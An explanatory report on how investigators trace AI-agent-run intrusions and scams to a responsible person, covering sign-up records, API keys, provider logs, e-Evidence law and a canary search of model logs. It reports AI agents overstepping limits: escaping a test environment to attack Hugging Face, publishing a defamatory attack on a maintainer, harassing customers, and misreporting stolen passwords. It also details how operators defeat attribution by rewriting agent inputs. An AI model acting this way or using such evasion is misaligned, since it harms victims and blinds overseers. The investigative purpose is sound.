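# Account, infrastructure and payment records as evidence of a person behind an AI-run operation

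## What it means for a person to be behind an AI-run operation

An AI agent is an AI model run in a loop with tools. Software gives the model a goal, the model picks an action such as opening a web page or running a command, and the software carries it out and returns the result so the model can pick the next one. Agents now break into computer networks, run scams and gather data without permission, sometimes for days without anyone typing instructions. Police, security staff and platforms' abuse teams who investigate such an operation want to know whether a person is behind it and, if so, who. Much of their evidence is ordinary business records of accounts, keys, bills, connections and payments.

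An operation that a news report calls "autonomous" may still have a person behind it, because the word describes how the work was done and doesn't identify who wanted it done. The Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE reports in *Claude from Anthropic stops the first agentic cyberattack thanks to early detection* that in September 2025 the AI company Anthropic found its model Claude carrying out espionage almost on its own, and attributed the campaign to a group with Chinese state backing. The headline of Otto (2026) mentions both the attackers and the automation: *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. In *BOSSAI*, the security company Acronis attributed a system of 12 agents, aimed at organisations in 11 countries, to a single operator.

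### One operation and the records it leaves

In an invented case, somebody rents a server from a hosting company and starts an agent on it. The agent relies on a model provider, a company that runs an AI model on its own servers and sells access to it. Every few seconds the agent sends the provider a description of its situation and receives the next step in return. Over a weekend it gets into the network of a freight company, copies the customer files and leaves a note demanding payment to a cryptocurrency address. The note links to a negotiation page on a domain name that somebody registered the Friday before.

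The server belongs to a cloud account, the customer record under which someone rents computers and storage. The account includes contact details, a payment method, and a history of sign-ins and machines started. Several people and any number of programs can use the same account.

The agent attaches an API key to each request it sends to the model. The key is a secret string that lets a program use a paid service and charges the use to an account, and anyone who copies it can spend on that account. According to Google Cloud's *Manage API keys*, a standard key ties a request to a project for billing and "doesn't identify a principal". Google uses "principal" to mean an identity whose permissions its system can check. This report uses the word more broadly below, but a key doesn't identify a principal in that sense either.

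A command-and-control link is the channel through which an attacker's software or agent sends back information and receives instructions. In the freight case, one link runs from the company's machines to the rented server. A second may or may not run from the server to somebody's laptop.

The address in the note is a blockchain address, a string of characters to which anyone can send cryptocurrency. The blockchain is a public ledger, kept jointly by many computers, that shows every amount entering or leaving the address but gives no names. This address belongs to a self-custodial wallet, which means that no company manages the money or checks the holder's identity. Whoever has the wallet's secret key controls the money, and a program can hold that key as easily as a person can.

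By Monday the records of the weekend lie with several businesses that have no dealings with one another.

| Holder | What it has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Freight company (the victim) | Log-in attempts, commands run on its machines, the network address they came from, the note | The model, the accounts, anyone beyond the rented server |
| Hosting company | Name and email address as the customer gave them, means of payment, sign-in times and addresses, the server itself | The purpose of the rental |
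| Model provider | The text that the agent sent and the model's replies, with times, key and account | What the agent did with the replies |
| Domain registrar (the seller of the domain name) | Contact details as the buyer gave them, payment, sign-ins | Who wrote or runs the page |
| Cryptocurrency exchange | Identity documents, deposits, withdrawals, a linked bank account | Everything, unless the ransom reaches one of its customers |

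Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, call the central problem the observability gap. The victim's side can see the act but not the account behind it, while the model provider can see the account and the text passing through it but not the act. They accept that investigators can already use legal process to join platform records, infrastructure logs and financial trails in a single case. But each case takes a separate investigation across several organisations, and they expect agents to produce incidents faster than anyone can investigate them this way. An operator who runs a model on private hardware has no model provider, so that row of their table does not apply.

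Legal process mostly yields facts about a customer. For internet service providers in the United States, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Subscriber Data Obtainable by Subpoena from Internet Service Providers* lists eight items, including name, address, session times, length of service, any temporarily assigned network address, and the means and source of payment. The underlying statute, 18 U.S.C. § 2703, does not require the government to notify the customer. An investigator can learn a good deal from these items about who subscribed and how the account was paid for, but none of them records what the subscriber wanted.

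### Four roles

The agent is the software that acts. Its operator is whoever deploys it and keeps it running. The account holder is the person or organisation whose name is on an account the operation uses. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for, who set its goal or can direct or stop it.

Often one person is operator, account holder and principal at once, but in the freight case these could just as well be separate parties. A student short of money might have let somebody open the cloud account with her passport. She would then be the account holder, and more exactly a straw holder, which is a real person whose identity is on an account that somebody else uses. The operator might be a freelance programmer who set up the agent and runs it, and the principal might be the programmer's client, a rival freight firm that picked the target. The hosting company's file would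 identify only the student.

Chocron and colleagues treat two of these roles as one, since in their model the operator "builds and deploys the agent and holds the account". That suits a method meant to find the account, which would identify the student. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for agent identity in China, is more careful and notes that a trace can end at a specific legal person who is not the responsible party.

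The distinction is older than AI agents. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Lin separates three answers to the question of who did it: a machine, the person who pressed the keys or otherwise set the intrusion in motion, and the party ultimately responsible. In his example, a US Defense Department computer is attacked from a machine in Arkansas whose 84-year-old owner knows nothing about it. George, a Chinese citizen in Greece, has taken over her computer. He belongs to a Russian crime group whose head is a close friend of a Russian intelligence officer. Forensic work may trace the attack to Arkansas and then to Greece, but it cannot by itself establish on whose behalf George acted. Lin thinks that identifying the party ultimately responsible always involves legal and political judgement as well as fact. With an AI agent, there may be nobody at a keyboard when the break-in happens.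 The second answer is then whoever started the agent, perhaps days earlier and with a single sentence.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call the link from an AI's action to a human principal "thin" identity, and compare it to the "know your customer" (KYC) identity checks that banks must run. They regard the link as necessary but not sufficient for holding people to account, because an identified principal may still have had little control over what the agent did.

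### Four cases

How much control the principal had, and whether there still is one, divides AI-run operations into four cases.

On Saturday evening the freelance programmer reads the agent's progress report and tells it to switch from the payroll system to the customer files. The operation is directed because a person is choosing its targets.

Suppose instead that on Friday the programmer types an instruction to get money out of freight companies, closes the laptop and looks again only when a payment has arrived. This operation is "launched and left", meaning that a person set the goal and then withdrew. Most people would blame the programmer about as much as before, but the records show far less human activity, with one message from a person at the start and then a weekend of machine traffic.

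In the third case, the operator runs the agent but never asked for what the agent did. Chocron and colleagues imagine a company that tells an agent to reduce cancellations. The agent discovers that making customers feel guilty works, and escalates until it is harassing them. They put in the same class the 2026 intrusion in which an OpenAI agent got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

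A smaller incident shows how hard it can be to place a real operation among these cases. In early 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun offered code to Matplotlib, a widely used Python plotting library. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, rejected it, and the agent published a long personal attack on Shambaugh. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. Shambaugh's follow-up post, copied in AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), quotes the operator, who called the project a "social experiment" and claimed to have supervised the agent in messages of five to ten words, without telling it to attack anyone or reading the attack before it was published. Shambaugh, who had studied the evidence closely, put the chance that the agent wrote the attack without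 instruction or approval at 75%, that the operator directed or approved it at 20%, and that a human was posing as an agent at 5%.

Last, an operation may have no principal, meaning that nobody now directs the agent, pays for it or can stop it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) gives the simplest example, in which the owner dies and the agent keeps running. Prepaid credit or money the agent earned itself could keep the server up for a while. Somebody did start such an agent, and the hosting company may have a real name on file. This case differs from a launched-and-left operation because no living person could step in.

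### Reading a record

For any single record the useful question is this: is the record more to be expected if a person directs the operation than if nobody does? Where the answer is "about equally", the record does nothing to settle whether a person is directing, however incriminating it looks. (Putting a number on "more to be expected" turns the question into what statisticians call a likelihood ratio.)

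In the freight case, the server has to be paid for whether or not anyone is directing the agent, so a paid invoice does little to distinguish a directed operation from one that somebody launched and left. A sign-in to the server at 9:10 on Saturday, followed by the agent switching targets at 9:20, is stronger evidence of direction, because that sequence is expected if a person gave an order and would otherwise be a coincidence.

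In the MJ Rathbun case, the timing of the agent's activity is good evidence that software wrote the posts but poor evidence that nobody ordered them. The code request, the attack and a later apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity, and posts of around a thousand words followed one another too quickly for a human to have researched and typed them. Shambaugh lists this as evidence of autonomous operation, but an agent ordered to attack would have written just as fast. The messages between operator and agent during those hours would have shown whether the operator ordered the attack, but Shambaugh had no activity logs beyond what the agent did on the code-sharing site GitHub. The operator had also switched between models from several providers, so that no single company had a full record of the agent's activity.

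A bill usually names the person whose money or credit the operation used, but that person may have made no decision about the operation. Some people leave API keys exposed. *Your Google API Key Might Be Paying for Someone Else's AI* (D'Elia, 2026) describes cloud customers who wake up to huge charges for Google's Gemini models, whether or not they use Gemini themselves. Others lend their identity, as the student did, or pay for an agent that somebody else then steers. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports case studies in which agents, under guidance, acted against the interests of their nominal owner, going as far as destroying files and mounting denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service until it stops working.

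American courts have faced the same problem with internet connections. In *Cobbler Nevada, LLC v. Gonzalez* (2018), a film-piracy case summarised by Justia, the copyright owner could show only that the defendant was the registered subscriber of the connection involved. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this did not support a reasonable inference that the subscriber was the infringer, since several people and devices may share a connection. The owner had to allege "something more". Lin similarly notes that if John Doe's car killed a pedestrian, it does not follow that John Doe was driving. The car's owner is still the first person to visit, as is the person who paid a server bill, because that person may be the operator or may know who borrowed the card.

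The opposite mistake is to conclude that there is no person because a search found no name. Records can be missing or inconclusive for reasons unrelated to whether a person was involved. Lin notes that an internet provider may keep its record of which customer had which address only briefly, or may have many customers sharing one address. In the Hugging Face intrusion, a large and well-known company was running the agent, yet Chocron and colleagues recount that nothing in the attack traffic gave Hugging Face a standard way to identify it. The link emerged only when OpenAI's and Hugging Face's investigations came together.

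People sometimes hide their role in an AI-run operation even when they have done nothing wrong. Arbel and colleagues point out that anyone who makes or uses AI agents risks liability, and so will prefer, other things equal, that the agents' actions be hard to trace to them. Nobody had identified the person who operated the AI agent MJ Rathbun, and that person stayed anonymous even while publishing an explanation.

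Failure to find a name is evidence against a person's involvement only if the search would probably have found one. If investigators in the freight case had only the victim's logs, the lack of a name would not be evidence, because those logs would look the same with or without a programmer. Suppose instead that they had the server, the complete model logs and every sign-in to the hosting account for six months, and found no human message, visit or top-up after the first day. Anyone steering the agent would have had to avoid leaving all three, so this would be evidence that nobody was directing the operation. It would be much weaker evidence against someone having launched the agent and left it to run, since a programmer who did nothing more after the first day would leave the same records.

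## Registration records and identity checks

Investigators trying to identify a person usually start with the records a company created when its customer signed up. In the freight case, somebody had to register with the hosting company before the agent could run on its server, and somebody had to buy the domain name for the negotiation page. Both companies kept details from those sign-ups, and several of those details point to other companies that hold their own records.

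### What a sign-up leaves behind

| Item | How it gets into the file | Where it can lead | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | The customer types it and clicks a link in a test message | The mail company's own sign-up file | Anyone can open a free mailbox, and software can click the link |
| Phone number | The customer types back a code from a text message | The phone company's subscriber | The number may be prepaid or on short loan |
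| Network address | The website logs it automatically, with the time | The internet provider's subscriber | The connection may run through a relay or a stranger's machine |
| Device data | The browser sends its type, language, time zone and similar settings | Other accounts opened from the same device | Software can send false settings |
| Payment card | The card issuer approves a charge | The bank's identity file | The card may be stolen or prepaid |
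| Identity document | The customer uploads a photo, often with a live picture of their face | A named person | The document may be borrowed, stolen or forged |

Few companies collect all six items. A small web service may require only an email address, a bank has to check identity, and cloud companies vary in what they require. A customer who invents a name can still reveal their identity through one of the other items, for instance by connecting once from home or by giving a phone number that also belongs to an old social media account.

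Europol and Eurojust's *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2026) includes a survey of 197 law enforcement respondents in the EU about their requests to online companies in 2024. They ranked connection logs, phone numbers and the network address used at registration as the most useful data. The registration address probably ranks so high because it dates from before the crime, when the customer may have been less careful. 8% of respondents named AI platforms among the services most relevant to their investigations, up from 0% the year before.

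The information in a sign-up file all dates from one moment, so it can help identify who launched an operation but is of little use in showing whether anyone was directing it. A hosting company would hold identical sign-up files for a programmer who steered the agent all weekend and one who started it on Friday and left it alone.

### Domain names

A domain registrar collects the buyer's name, postal address, email address and phone number. ICANN, the body that coordinates the domain name system, requires the registrar to confirm that the email address or phone number works, but does not require it to look at an identity document. Anyone could read these details in a public directory called WHOIS until 2018, when the EU's data protection law took effect and ICANN let registrars withhold most of them.

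Two practices now hide the buyer of a domain name. A registrar can redact the buyer's details, keeping them on file but leaving them out of the public directory. A proxy service lists its own name and address in the directory instead of its customer's. *WHOIS Contact Data Availability and Registrant Classification Study* (2021), by the consultancy Interisle, found that registrars and registries were redacting contact data for 57% of names under generic endings such as .com. Including names registered through proxies, the public could not identify the holders of 86.5% of names, up from 24% before the change. These figures are five years old, but they show that blank entries are normal, so finding one for the freight company's attackers would not distinguish them from most legitimate businesses.

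A domain registrant's hidden details usually still exist, but an investigator has to know which company to ask. If the registrar's file contains only the name of a proxy service, the investigator asks the proxy service next. The details it provides may be invented, since the registrar only had to confirm a working email address. Even so, they come with payment records and the IP addresses used to sign in, and the same customer may have bought other domain names.

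### Getting the non-public records

In the United States, federal law lets investigators obtain basic subscriber details by subpoena. For other account records, such as a log of the account's connections to other machines, they generally need a court order based on specific facts that make the records relevant. For the contents of messages, they need a warrant, which requires probable cause.

The company that holds the records is often in another country. Europol's *Growing number of data requests and complex legal landscape among key challenges* reports that over half of criminal investigations involve a cross-border request for electronic evidence. The traditional route is mutual legal assistance, a slow process in which one state asks another to obtain the evidence under its own law. When Europol and Eurojust asked judicial authorities for their three main problems with such requests to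 countries outside the EU, 73% named the length of the procedure and 37% said that replies were often partial.

Police often write to companies directly and ask them to cooperate voluntarily. In a sample of eight large online companies, 76% of EU requests succeeded in 2024, the highest rate in the survey series. But 82% of the 303,289 requests in that sample went to Google and Meta, which both have staff who work mainly on such requests. A small hosting company on another continent may not answer.

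Since 18 August 2026 the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has offered a compulsory alternative. An authority in one member state can send an order directly to a company's office or legal representative in another, wherever the data is stored. As Judge-Raza explains in *EU e-Evidence* (2026), a company with no premises in Europe is also covered if it has a significant number of users there or aims its services at them. Companies generally have 10 days to produce the data, or eight hours if there is an imminent threat to someone's life or safety or to critical infrastructure. Fines can reach 2% of worldwide annual turnover.

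How hard an order is to get depends on the kind of data. The text of the regulation, in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2018)225*, sets out three categories:

- **Subscriber data** covers the name, billing details, phone number and email address, along with technical data from the moment of registration. A prosecutor can order it for any criminal offence.
- **Traffic data** includes the times at which a user logged in and out. It normally takes a judge, and an offence that carries a maximum sentence of at least three years or appears on a list of exceptions, which includes attacks on information systems.
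- **Content data** means text, images and the like, under the same conditions as traffic data.

Network addresses requested only to identify a user fall under the easier conditions. A prosecutor can therefore quickly learn who opened the hosting account, but needs a judge's approval to get the sign-in times that might show whether anyone was directing the agent on Saturday.

The regulation explicitly covers domain registrars and proxy services, and a hosting company qualifies because it stores customers' data. It is less clear that a model provider qualifies. If its users can't communicate with one another through the service, it qualifies only if storage is "a defining component" of the service, and a company that takes in text and sends back replies could dispute that. The regulation excludes financial services, so although a hosting company must hand over the payment details it holds,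 getting records from the bank that issued the card requires a different kind of request. Judge-Raza warns that if a US company hands over the content of communications, the disclosure may conflict with the US Stored Communications Act even when the European order is valid.

Lawyers from Bird & Bird, writing in Irish Legal News' *e-Evidence Orders are coming, what can your organisation do to prepare?*, see indications that authorities have begun issuing the new orders, and list Germany, Finland, Italy, Slovakia and Sweden among the states that can issue them. For now, an order can go only to a representative in a state that has written the accompanying directive into national law. Denmark is outside the scheme, and French magistrates cannot use it because France has not passed the necessary law. Clubic's *Les magistrats français réclament l'outil européen qui doit accélérer leurs enquêtes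 numériques* (2026) reports that several have complained to the government.

### How long the records last

The regulation covers only data that a company still has when the order arrives. Of the EU judicial authorities in the Europol and Eurojust survey, 41% had asked a foreign company for data in 2024 and found that it no longer existed. Another 43% had made no such requests, so the figure is about 72% among those who had. A third of those who had run into the problem said it significantly affected the case. These figures are based on only 63 responses.

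How long a record lasts depends mostly on who holds it. US banks must keep a customer's identifying information for five years after the account closes. ICANN requires registrars to keep certain registration data for at least 15 months after they stop managing a name. The EU has had no common rule on how long internet providers must keep records of which customer had which IP address since its Court of Justice struck down the Data Retention Directive in 2014, and national laws differ. The court ruled in April 2024 that states may require providers to keep everyone's IP addresses to fight crime, if the providers store them strictly apart from data such as names.

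Investigators can require a provider to keep data while they prepare a full request for it. A European Preservation Order lasts 60 days and can be extended by 30, or for longer once the authority confirms that it has requested production. A preservation request under US law lasts 90 days and can be renewed for another 90.

These differences matter when somebody launches an agent and leaves it running, because months may pass between the sign-up and the crime. By then the internet provider may have deleted its record of who was using the IP address at sign-up, while the passport scan and the bank's file still exist. An investigator who starts late in the freight case could get the student's name but not the record showing that the sign-up came from the programmer's flat.

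### A real name can be the wrong one

Christina Chapman kept dozens of laptops running in her Arizona home. They belonged to US companies that believed they had hired Americans to work remotely. North Korean IT workers abroad did the work, connecting to the laptops over the internet so that they appeared to be in the United States. The scheme involved 309 US companies and the stolen identities of 68 Americans, and generated more than $17 million, according to the US Justice Department, which announced Chapman's 102-month prison sentence in July 2025. Investigators seized more than 90 laptops when they searched the house in October 2023.

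An employer who checked its own files would have found a real American's name, a delivery address in Arizona and an ordinary American internet connection. These records agreed because the same scheme had produced them all. The American whose name was used had no part in it. Chapman, the person at the address, was guilty of a serious crime but had not written the code or set the scheme's aims. To trace the scheme from her to the workers, and then to whoever collected their wages, investigators needed evidence that no employer had. An operator could run an AI agent through the same kind of borrowed address.

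A rented identity is a better lead than a stolen one because its owner has dealt with whoever rented it. The 68 Americans whose identities were stolen had no such contact and could tell investigators almost nothing. The student in the freight case met, messaged or took money from whoever wanted her passport, and her phone may still hold the conversation.

A hosting account may belong to a shell company whose only listed director is a professional nominee, a person paid to lend their name to many companies. Whether anyone has a record of the real owner depends on the country. In March 2025, the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners to it, so to identify the owners of many of these companies, investigators have to go through banks, tax filings or the agent who set the company up.

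### Can an AI agent open the account itself?

An account is evidence that a person was involved at least once only to the extent that agents cannot complete the sign-up themselves. This evidence was already weak for simple accounts and is getting weaker for the rest.

*RepliBench* (2025), by Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, tested five leading models on the skills an agent would need to copy itself across the internet unaided, including getting money and computers. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. The models could start machines at cloud companies but had trouble with know-your-customer checks. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute put the success rate on its self-replication tests at 60%, up from 5% in 2023, but this overall score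 does not show how much of the gain came from identity checks. Models have improved a great deal in the year since, so their trouble with these checks in early 2025 is a poor guide to what an agent can do now.

Identity checks can be weak, whether a person or an AI is taking them. In February 2024, a reporter for the news site 404 Media passed a cryptocurrency exchange's identity check with a computer-generated picture of a fake document. Checks that require a live face or an in-person visit are harder for software to pass, though an AI agent with money might pay a person to complete that step.

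A completed identity check is decent evidence that a person took part at sign-up, and stricter checks are better evidence. The check doesn't show whether that person was the principal, a straw holder or a hired helper. Proof that an AI agent filled in the form wouldn't suggest that the operation had no principal, because a programmer who wants 20 accounts would naturally tell an agent to open them.

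### Tying agents to people in advance

Several proposals would spare investigators this search by linking each agent to a responsible party before it acts. The link needs a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce and other parties can check. A name that the agent gives for itself is not enough. In the story that opens *How to Count AIs*, an agent gives a model name and build number and authorises a step that leads to a crime, but nobody will admit to owning the agent.

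Arbel and colleagues propose establishing this link, which they call "thin" identity, through a new kind of company, the "A-corp". AIs would run the company, but the law would require identifiable humans to own it. The owners would give a digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other AIs. Any contract or payment made with the certificate could be traced to the owners, and an action taken without it would not legally count as the company's.

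This gives an agent a strong reason to carry the certificate when it wants to rent a server or open an account, but not when it wants to break into a freight company, which it can do whether or not the law recognises it. If hosting companies refused uncertified agents, the scheme could still catch that agent earlier, when it tried to rent a server. The programmer could get around this by renting the server in person or in the student's name. Arbel and colleagues themselves expect that voluntary adoption won't be enough.

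A system in China splits the records linking AI agents to a person between two government agencies. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, written partly by staff of two of the bodies involved, describes the system as built and due to open to the public in the third quarter of 2026. A person proves their identity once, then registers each agent's public key, which others use to check the agent's signatures. The Ministry of Public Security knows who the person is but not which agents are theirs, while the State Information Center knows only which agents belong to a given pseudonym. Platforms and trading partners get neither piece of information. To identify the person behind an agent, a legal authority has to compel both agencies.

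The paper calls this "split-knowledge binding" and acknowledges that the split is institutional rather than mathematical. A state that controls both agencies could combine the halves, although doing so would leave a procedural record at each agency. Incomplete coverage is a larger problem for an investigator. A service can require a signed credential with every call, which ties each act to an agent, but services that do not require accountability may accept calls without one.

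Binding of this kind is already becoming routine inside organisations. The same paper describes commercial identity systems that register every agent a company runs, tie it cryptographically to a verified human or organisational sponsor, and keep its activity open to audit. This is most useful when an agent does something its operator never ordered, because the company can find out which team was responsible and stop the agent. How widely an organisation can apply such controls depends on who governs the other agents involved. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems that one organisation governs alone, shared environments with agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. An organisation can apply its controls fully only in the first. Hugging Face could not have learned whose agent was attacking it from an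 internal register at OpenAI unless the agent's traffic had carried an identifier that Hugging Face could check. Reid and colleagues also leave aside principals who break the agreed rules, who are usually the ones criminal investigators are looking for.

Most agents currently carry no identifier that an outsider can check, so the lack of one is not evidence of anything. If 90% of law-abiding operators' agents carried one but only 5% of criminals' agents did, a criminal's agent would be 9.5 times as likely as a law-abiding operator's to lack one (95% against 10%). That would be a good reason to block an agent without an identifier or examine it more closely. It would not suggest that the agent had no principal, since the usual explanation would be a person who preferred not to register.

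If an agent's owner died, the agent might keep signing its requests with a valid identifier until someone revoked it. Investigators would trace the identifier to the right person, but that person could no longer stop the agent.

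## API keys and the model provider's logs

A model provider's log grows with every step the agent takes, whereas a sign-up file describes a single moment. In the freight case, the log could contain the programmer's instruction, every message since, and the account the provider charged for them.

### One model call

At 2:14 on Sunday morning, the agent on the rented server lists the contents of a folder. Its software then sends the provider a request containing the API key, the programmer's goal, the steps so far and the folder listing. The provider's computers check the key, look up its account, run the model and send back a reply, perhaps an instruction to open the third file. They also add the cost of the call to the account's bill.

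Chocron and colleagues assume that a provider records each call's input, output, time and account, along with a session identifier that groups the calls from one run. The key itself is uninformative. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), from a lawsuit over stolen keys, describes a key for the company's Azure OpenAI service as 52 random letters and numbers.

Models generally retain nothing between calls, so the agent's software has to send the goal and the history again each time. This helps investigators, because the log of a single call can contain an instruction that somebody typed days or months earlier. But long-running agents often replace old messages with a summary to save space, and the original wording may then be lost.

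The provider doesn't see the agent's tools, the machine the agent runs on, or any edits the operator's software makes before sending a request. It can still infer a good deal, because the result of one command usually comes back in the next request. But the operator controls the software that sends those results and could alter them.

### How long the text lasts

By default, OpenAI keeps API prompts and responses for up to 30 days to monitor abuse, along with the scores its classifiers (automatic filters for signs of misuse) give them. Microsoft also stores prompts and responses for up to 30 days. Anthropic's *API and data retention* says the company keeps no conversation content by default, except for certain models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, for which it requires 30-day retention. If a classifier flags text as breaking the rules, Anthropic keeps the inputs and outputs for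 up to two years and the scores for up to seven.

Approved business customers can arrange for a provider not to store their text, which is called zero data retention. Even then, Anthropic keeps classifier results, and OpenAI keeps an audit log of changes to users, keys and settings. An investigator might therefore learn that somebody created a key at 18:02 on Friday, or that a classifier rated Saturday's traffic as probable hacking, without being able to read the text.

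More records survive if the operator used an agent service that the provider hosts. Transcripts from Claude Managed Agents, for example, normally stay on file until the customer deletes them. If a customer buys access to Claude through Amazon Bedrock or a version that Google manages, Amazon or Google handles the data instead. Anthropic also lets eligible organisations keep the safety data in their own storage, so if one of them were the suspect, it would hold the evidence itself.

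The freight company discovers the break-in on Monday, early enough for investigators to ask the model provider to preserve its logs. If the company had taken two months to notice, the provider might have kept only flagged text.

### An attribution from the provider's side

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the company's own account of the September 2025 campaign. The investigation began when the company detected the group's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Over the next ten days, it banned accounts as it found them and notified the affected organisations. It counted about 30 targets and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

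The company estimated from the volume and timing of requests that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several operations per second, far faster than anyone could type. People chose the targets and decided when to move from scouting to attack, whether to use stolen passwords, and which data to take. In one sequence Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and writing code to exploit it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

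People directed this operation, even though they did only a small part of the work. The victims' logs would have shown the fast machine traffic but not the approvals between stages. The text of the model calls is therefore among the best records an investigator can get for telling whether somebody directed an operation or launched it and left it to run.

That text can also mislead. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences, so a reader who believed the prompts would have looked for the wrong principal. Claude, in turn, sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery, so its log alone could not establish which break-ins had succeeded.

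The report doesn't explain why Anthropic blames a Chinese state-sponsored group. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, gave some reasons in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and its targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The usage logs showed that the group worked mostly from nine to six, never at weekends, and apparently paused during a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was other evidence that could not be made public.

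The working hours are good evidence that people were directing the operation. An unattended agent could keep running through the weekend, but one that needs a person's approval has to wait until Monday. The hours are much weaker evidence that those people worked for a government, since employees of a private contractor would keep the same hours and an impostor could imitate them. The overlap in infrastructure might be stronger evidence of a government's involvement, but outsiders couldn't judge it without seeing the network addresses.

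Critics objected to this gap. Security reports usually include indicators of compromise, such as network addresses and file names, that other organisations can look for in their own records. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* pointed out that this report had none, and The Stack reported similar complaints from security professionals. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the report contained no actionable intelligence. China's foreign ministry said that Anthropic had made accusations without evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*.

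Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. Those partners could compare the indicators with their own records, but the public had to take the attribution largely on trust. Anthropic has since become more open, and its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives indicators for several cases, including network addresses and domain names the attackers used.

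### Getting from the victim to the account

Anthropic could start from its own logs because it noticed the misuse first. If the victim notices first, investigators have to find one session among perhaps millions, without knowing which provider has it. Chocron and colleagues propose planting a signal, which they call a canary, in something the agent will read. The agent's software passes the signal to the model, and the provider can search its logs for the signal.

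The simplest canary is a distinctive string of characters, such as the reference code RMA-7T4Q19 in a message to a support agent. Any long string works if no other session in the period contains it. The freight company may therefore already have canaries, because the names of its internal files probably passed through the agent's requests on Sunday morning.

A planted code works well if the operator isn't hiding. In the tests, exact search found every code planted in a conversation or in a test server's responses. The method would suit an incident like the Hugging Face intrusion, where the company running the agent had no reason to disguise its traffic. But a criminal operator can add software that rewrites everything the agent reads before the provider receives it, which can destroy the code without changing the meaning.

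For such operators Chocron and colleagues use canaries that consist of meaning or style, such as the mood of a caller or the layout and purpose of a web page. Many sessions contain an angry caller, but few contain a particular combination of several such properties at a particular time. The protocol has four steps:

1. The authority, which might be a police force or a platform's abuse team, draws up a list of *n* properties that suit the setting. It picks *k* of them at random, keeps the choice secret and works them into something the agent will read.
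2. It notes when the agent read the material. It sends each participating provider the *k* properties, a threshold *m*, and a short time window around that moment.
3. The provider uses a classifier to count how many of the *k* properties appear in each session that was active in the window. It lists the sessions with at least *m*, highest scores first.
4. Staff review the list. The provider can then warn or suspend an account, or give the result to the authority for further investigation or legal process.

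If the agent answers messages on the freight company's negotiation page, the authority can write to it there. Otherwise the authority has to predict where the agent will go next and leave marked material there, with an alarm that goes off when something reads it. If the prediction is wrong, the agent won't read the marked material, and a search of the provider's logs won't find it.

### How well the search works

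The researchers tested the protocol on 200,000 synthetic conversations, on pages from a public archive of the web, and on an agent attacking 15 websites that they had built with deliberate security holes. These results are for five planted properties (*k* = 5):

| Setting | Threshold *m* | Marked sessions found | Found after general rewording | Found after informed rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
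|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Cyberattacks | 4 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

In informed rewriting, the evader knows the whole list of *n* properties but not which *k* the authority chose. It changes every listed property it finds. Conversations are affected most because a short message may express a property only once, while a web page repeats its purpose in headings, menus and text.

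Some of these figures may be too favourable. The marked web pages and cyberattack sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more text. The researchers did not test how much this affected the results. The false-match rate for cyberattacks is based on only 150 sessions.

Choosing the properties at random makes it hard to evade the search by removing only some of them. The researchers' list for conversations had 30 properties. With *k* = 5 and *m* = 3, an evader has to remove at least three of the five chosen. An evader who could remove properties perfectly would escape about 19% of the time by removing 10 of the 30, and half the time by removing 15. To be certain of escaping, the evader would have to remove 28.

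Rewriting also damages what the agent reads. In conversations with nine planted properties, informed rewriting reduced detection from 100% to 84.7%, but it also made messages more than twice as long and removed 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers. A scam agent working from such text could easily get a victim's name or bank balance wrong. In the cyberattack tests with six planted properties, rewriting cut the share of challenges the agent solved from 39% to 17%. This damage was measured in different settings from the detection rates in the table, so these figures don't show how much damage accompanied those reductions.

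An evader who also knows *k* and *m* can discard any input that shows at least *m* of the listed properties. This blocks every match, but ordinary inputs often show at least *m* of them too. With *k* = 9 and *m* = 6, the evader would have to discard 84.0% of unmarked conversations, so a romance scammer would ignore about five out of six victims. The share is lower for unmarked web pages, at 45.9% (*k* = 7, *m* = 6), and for unmarked cyberattack sessions, at 42.7% (*k* = 7, *m* = 7).

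### Why most matches are wrong

A search can find nearly every marked session and still produce a list of almost entirely innocent customers. Suppose the window contains the agent's conversation and 10,000 unmarked ones. With *k* = 5 and *m* = 3, a false-match rate of 1.5% gives about 150 false matches alongside the one true match. Each conversation on the list then has less than a 1% chance of being the agent's.

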